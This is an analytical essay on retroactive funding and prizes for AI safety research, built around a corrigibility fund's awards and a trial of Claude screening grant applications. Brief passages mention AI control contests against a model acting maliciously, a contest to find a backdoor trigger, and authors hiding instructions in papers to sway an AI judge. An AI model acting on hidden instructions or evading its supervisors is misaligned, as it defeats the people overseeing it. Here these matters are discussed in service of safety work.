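| AI Alignment Prize | Christiano | Two or three judges | A purse for the best entries | Weeks | $60,000 | Ended as entries fell |
| Optimism, Round 3 | Optimism | 145 voters | Median vote, scaled to the budget | Varied | About $90 million | Programme paused in 2026 |
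| Sempere's grant comparisons | None | Six researchers | None | Four years | None | Evaluators often contradicted themselves |
| GiveWiki | None | Ten recruits, some inactive | Credits for past donors | About a year | $700,000 in stated budgets | Little sign of new donations |
| Manifund's forecasting round | Alexander and Manifund | Five judges | Median valuation, raised for two projects | Six months after investment | $31,125 | Most investors lost money |

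The only evaluators who clearly waited several years had no money to hand out.

Since July 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, a newer funder, has been making many of the same choices in public. It supports work on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, runs the fund as an unpaid volunteer. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half of it for finished work. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports that he paid $27,000 in July and another $48,000 on 30 September. He hopes to award more than $60,000 in December. He calls these awards prizes, but they are mostly retroactive funding, because he chose each amount after the work was done.

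### Eligible work and dates

Harms finds work for the awards by watching forums and preprint sites himself and inviting tips by email, rather than asking researchers to apply. This saves authors some paperwork, but one reader will miss things. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Harms (2026) admits that he missed *Corrigibility Transformation* when it came out. In that paper, Hudson (2025) tries to construct goals that accept later changes. Harms considers it perhaps the clearest advance of the past year and paid $14,000 for it. An organiser should let anyone nominate work, especially people who have used it.

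Hudson posted *Corrigibility Transformation* in October 2025, almost a year before the award. By then ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted the paper, and the reviewers' approval could give Harms some reassurance about its quality. But his announcement had promised the awards for research done in 2026. The paper may have qualified because of the conference, or Harms may have relaxed the rule. Either way, someone with a good 2025 paper could have read the announcement and decided not to mention it. A safer rule would accept anything published between one and five years before the round.

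Harms also allows good work to win again in later years, which lets him pay more as the evidence improves, but this can become expensive. Suppose a paper is equally likely to turn out to be worth $0 or $40,000. If the organiser pays the average of $20,000 now and adds $20,000 later if the paper turns out to be worth $40,000, she spends $30,000 on average for a paper worth $20,000 on average, because she can't reclaim the first payment if it turns out to be worth nothing. The first payment should therefore be low and reflect only the value she is already fairly sure of.

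### Salaried researchers and shared credit

Unlike The Impact Purchase, Harms's fund lets people combine its grants with salaries and other awards. But Harms deliberately gave no awards to several of the most important thinkers on corrigibility, including Christiano, because he had little money and preferred active researchers who hadn't already "made it."

That is a sensible way to spend $48,000, but the list of payments doesn't show whose research was worth the most. An organiser can separate the value of research from the decision about whom to fund by assessing everyone's work, publishing the assessments and paying only the people she wants to support. She might then value a paper by employees of an AI company at $80,000 and pay them nothing.

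Co-authors also have to divide the money. If the organiser pays $40,000 for a paper only after all four authors sign an agreement, an author who contributed one week of work can refuse to sign until the others offer $10,000. The organiser can avoid most such disputes by asking the authors for their shares when they accept the nomination, before anyone knows the amount, and letting the evaluators set the shares if the authors can't agree. When one nominated work builds on another, the same evaluators should assess both so that they don't credit the same result twice.

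### The cost of evaluation

Suppose the organiser has $500,000 and 40 nominated works. Three experts each spend half an hour on every work, then three hours on pairwise comparisons. Ten works go on to a deeper evaluation of 20 hours each. Everyone earns $150 an hour.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening 40 works | 69 | $10,350 |
| Evaluating ten works in depth | 200 | $30,000 |
| Payments to researchers | – | $459,650 |

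The deep evaluations take 6% of this pool. If the pool were $10,000, the size of The Impact Purchase, the same evaluations would cost three times that. If the organiser kept them to 6%, she could afford four hours of evaluation in total. A small round has to rely on quick impressions, which is a good reason to save up for one large round instead of running several small ones.

Two people could split the twenty hours for each work evenly. They could rerun some of its experiments, ask developers whether they use the method, and ask rival researchers what they would have done without it. They should write down their estimates before talking to each other and without seeing the screening scores, which are probably too high for the chosen works because of the winner's curse.

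The organiser could keep two of the ten places for works drawn at random from those that failed the screening. If the evaluators value one of them highly, the screening is missing good research. A single round is a weak test, because if four of the 32 rejected works were outstanding, two random draws would include at least one of them only about 24% of the time. Over five such rounds, the chance would rise to about 74%.

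### Turning assessments into payments

Dividing the $459,650 in proportion to assessed value makes each payment depend on how much the other works are worth. A paper assessed at $60,000 would get about $13,800 if the ten works were worth $2 million in total. If they were worth only $200,000, it would get about $138,000, more than twice its assessed value.

A fixed rate avoids this. The organiser could announce that she pays 25 cents per dollar of assessed value and carries over any unspent money. The $60,000 paper would get $15,000 in the poor year, and she would keep more than $400,000 for the next round. In the good year she would run slightly short and have to cut the rate to 23 cents. But a paper that cost $60,000 to write would need an assessed value of $240,000 for the payment to cover its cost, so she shouldn't expect a rate this low to finance research by itself.

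She also has to combine the evaluators' figures. Manifund used the median, but with two evaluators the median is the same as the average, so it offers no protection against one extreme opinion. If the two figures differ by more than a factor of three, she could pay a third person $1,500 for another ten hours. She should also read the evaluators' reasons, since a high figure may come from the only evaluator who knows that a developer adopted the method.

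### Reasons, conflicts of interest and secrets

In his first grant round, Harms made eight grants totaling $132,000 and published a summary of each project and why he liked it. He asked readers not to take the size of each award too seriously and said the amounts reflected only his own view, so the explanations are more informative than the amounts.

When a funder publishes her reasons, people also learn what to say to her. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), Harms describes becoming suspicious of applicants who cited his theory but seemed to understand it only superficially. He still thinks openness is worth it. This is less of a problem for a retroactive funder, because nobody can rewrite a finished paper to suit her taste, but authors can tailor their next one. She can limit this tailoring by publishing facts that are hard to fake, for example that two developers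 used a method and that use by a third would have raised the assessment by $20,000.

To avoid conflicts of interest, Harms gives nothing to himself, his family or anyone currently at MIRI. This strict rule is easy to check, but it excludes MIRI's research even if it is the best in the field, so an organiser with a similar rule should list such work as ineligible instead of leaving it out. The rule doesn't cover people Harms works with informally. He gave the largest grant, $35,000, to Ian Kahn, whom he openly describes as a primary colleague in discussing his theory of corrigibility. In a field this small, excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody to fund, but a second evaluator could judge their work.

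A funder's beliefs can bias her as much as her friendships do. In the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, one reader argued that public research on corrigibility does more harm than good, because AI systems that reliably obey could help a few people seize power. Harms disagreed, but replied that he had already set aside award money for a critic and might reward a strong argument of this kind. An organiser could go further and make sure one of each work's two evaluators doubts the whole approach behind it.

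Some safety work is too dangerous to publish, such as a new way to get past a model's safeguards on biological weapons. For this work, the organiser would be wrong to follow Harms, who tells grant applicants to expect their proposals to become public and counts a request for privacy as a small red flag. She would need two evaluators whom the affected company trusts, and she would have to pay without naming the discovery. Even a large payment to a known expert could reveal that a weakness exists. After the company has had time to fix the problems, she could publish only the number of confidential awards and their total value, which would at least show researchers that such work can earn money.

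### The commitment problem

The research already exists by the time the organiser is ready to pay. The ten finished works would be just as useful if she kept the $459,650 or spent it on grants. Paying the authors can add something new only by helping them with their next projects or by changing what researchers expect of later rounds.

Suppose researchers who trust her produce $700,000 worth of extra work each year, and she pays $500,000 for it. She gains $200,000 a year for as long as they trust her. If she once refuses to pay, she saves $500,000 and nobody believes her again. When the fund has a probability *p* of surviving from each year to the next, her expected future gain from paying is

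$200,000 × *p*/(1 − *p*).

This is more than $500,000 only if *p* is above about 71%. A fund that will probably close next year has no financial reason to keep its promise this year. Researchers who can see this have no reason to count on the promise, even if the fund's manager intends to pay.

The organiser can solve part of this problem by putting three years of funding into an account that can pay only for finished safety research, because she then gains nothing by holding the money back. She could still pay for the wrong work, so researchers would also need to see the evaluation rules and the evaluators' names in advance.

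Harms tells researchers that the fund may not last. If it continues into 2027, he intends to reserve some money for work from earlier years. He has also moved its grant applications to a platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that holds the fund's money. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* invites donors to split the cost of projects, rely on evaluators with good track records and "commit nothing in advance." These terms appeal to donors, but a researcher deciding whether to spend a year on a paper needs some commitment in advance.

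Promises of payment sometimes last for many years. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes. FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* (2026) describes how an AI agent claimed the money 19 years later, which Lisi could hardly have planned for. Anyone who makes a long-term promise of payment today should state whether research by AI agents qualifies, since an agent could produce hundreds of papers for each round.

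The awards so far are also much smaller than the funding available in advance. In September 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) offered founders of AI safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution, a new alignment organisation, had raised $160 million, more than 2,000 times the $75,000 that Harms paid to about two dozen researchers. His awards might lead some people to finish a paper, but few would plan a career around them.

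### Delaney's case for prizes

Oscar Delaney wants much more money to go to results. He argues in *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily check a solution and publicity adds to the reward. Prizes also suit donors who work at AI companies, because independent judges would reduce some researchers' worry about how it looks to take these donors' money.

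Most of his proposals are bounties or prizes with a goal set beforehand. He is most hopeful about technology for verifying how data centres use their chips. A funder could promise to buy a certain number of devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. In AI control, which tries to keep people safe even from a model that works against them, contestants could build a weak supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, he points to a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers had tampered with. He thinks policy work is too subjective for prizes.

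Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment well enough for a technical prize. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable once a varied panel of researchers agrees that the problem is solved, but he expects progress to come in many small steps. Annual awards for the best papers would reward those steps, but they would take up expert judges' time, and he isn't sure they are worth it. These awards resemble retroactive funding more than his other ideas do, and he suggests limiting them to people outside the leading AI companies because outsiders would care more about the cash.

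He also warns that contestants may exploit badly written conditions, or guess what a panel likes and produce that, and that a large prize can draw people away from more important work. Rivals also have a reason to hide their early results, so several teams may repeat the same steps. He proposes smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share them. A retroactive round that covers published tools and failed experiments can do this without extra rules, because an author has to share something before others can use it.

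Austin Chen of Manifund replied that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, encouraging them and giving them quick feedback. He also thinks the amount of prize money matters surprisingly little. In his view, Astral Codex Ten's book review contests have been very good at finding talented writers, while Open Philanthropy's far better-paid essay contests were not that good. He would like a Nobel-style prize for AI safety, in which the honour matters more than the money. Another reader, Chris Leong, answered that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

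Chen's first point fits what happened in Deep Funding, where most of the useful jurors came through personal contact. His second is harder to judge from a few contests that differed in many ways besides money. The largest advertised prize may also be a poor guide to what entrants can expect to win. AI Alignment Awards, an earlier contest partly about corrigibility, advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Its list of winners shows that the best of 118 submissions earned $16,000.

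### Does paying later save money?

Delaney also argues that if a funder's investments are growing very quickly, paying later could easily be worth more than twice as much as paying grants now. The arithmetic is right for the funder's own account, since $60,000 growing at 26% a year becomes $120,000 in three years.

But somebody has to pay for the research in the meantime, and that person could have invested the money instead. Suppose a paper costs $60,000 and is certain to succeed, and the retroactive funder pays three years later. The amount she saves depends on the return the paper's backer demands.

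| Backer's yearly return | Payment after three years | What the funder sets aside today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $79,900 | $39,900 |
| 26% | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 40% | $164,600 | $82,300 |

If the backer wants the same 26% return, the funder saves nothing compared with a $60,000 grant today. If the backer wants no return, as a university might, the funder saves half, but the university gives up the profit that the funder made. A researcher living on savings may be closer to the last row, or may not write the paper. If only half of such projects succeed, every figure in the last two columns doubles.

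High returns also come with risk. The people most likely to earn 26% a year own shares in AI companies, and those shares can fall. If the $60,000 shrinks to $30,000, the funder can't pay the $120,000 she promised. Delaney rightly advises keeping prize money somewhere with a very low risk of bankruptcy, but assets safe enough to guarantee a payment rarely earn 26%.

Waiting is most useful when it improves the assessment. If waiting three years would show whether developers adopted a method, the funder might accept a worse financial deal to find out. But waiting does harm beyond the financial loss if researchers put off the work because nobody would finance it, and AI companies then release models without it.

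### Evaluation by AI systems

Delaney's other reason to wait is that advanced AI may later do much of the judging. Harms has already tested this on grant applications. He read more than 100 and rated each as not promising, promising or very promising. He then gave 93 of them, along with a draft of his criteria, to separate copies of Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic.

The model gave the same rating as Harms in 73% of cases. But Harms had rejected about 75% of the applications, so, as he points out, rating every application "Not Promising" would have matched him more often. On the simpler question of whether an application had any promise, the model and Harms agreed about 79% of the time, compared with about 64% for two judges who each rejected about three-quarters of the applications at random.

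Claude rejected nearly half of the applications that Harms initially liked, or about 11% of all applications, but none that he had rated very promising. He later accepted most of these rejections, and he also changed his mind in favor of some applications that he had first dismissed. Claude seems to have been useful as a second opinion that made him look again. But its explanations may have persuaded him without being right, and nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

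The test also wasn't fully independent, because Claude could see his email replies to applicants, which sometimes hinted at his opinion. When he thought Claude had missed something, he added notes to the criteria and ran a newer model, Fable 5, to see whether the verdict changed. He noticed that Claude was impressed when an applicant's code passed as many tests as the applicant had claimed, although he wasn't worried about applicants lying about this. Claude was also bad at recognising applications written by another AI system.

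The process took him about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, while he was partly occupied with other things. At $150 an hour, that time cost $1,950, far less than the $30,000 for ten deep evaluations. But the process was a check on initial impressions, so it doesn't show that a model could replace the 20 hours spent on each deep evaluation.

A model can check more in finished research than in a proposal, because it can rerun code and search for later uses of a method. In July 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting, published AI-written assessments of safety projects. One found that Timaeus, a research group seeking funding, had since merged into the much larger Resolution, which greatly changed what a donation would achieve. Another concluded that many AI developers and government institutes were already using tools from a group called Transluce privately,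 but would rarely say so in public. A model that searches only public records would therefore undervalue those tools, and a human evaluator who can phone a developer would have the advantage. These examples come from the seller, so they show its system at its best.

Authors will also adapt to an AI judge. They could hide instructions to it in a paper, or learn which phrases raise its scores and use them everywhere. Harms saw no sign of hidden instructions, and they wouldn't have changed his decisions, because he used Claude only as a check. A round that paid whatever a model recommended would give people a much stronger reason to try these tactics. Asking a model to judge the value of research on whether people can control models like it also creates a conflict of interest.

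The organiser of the $500,000 round could test an AI evaluator fairly cheaply. She would have it assess all 40 works before the human evaluators began, then compare its figures with theirs on the ten works they studied. If it ranked those ten much as they did, she might let it choose more of the candidates next time. Agreement on ten works would be weak evidence, and the humans and the model could make the same mistakes, so she should also compare both sets of figures with what developers are using a few years later.
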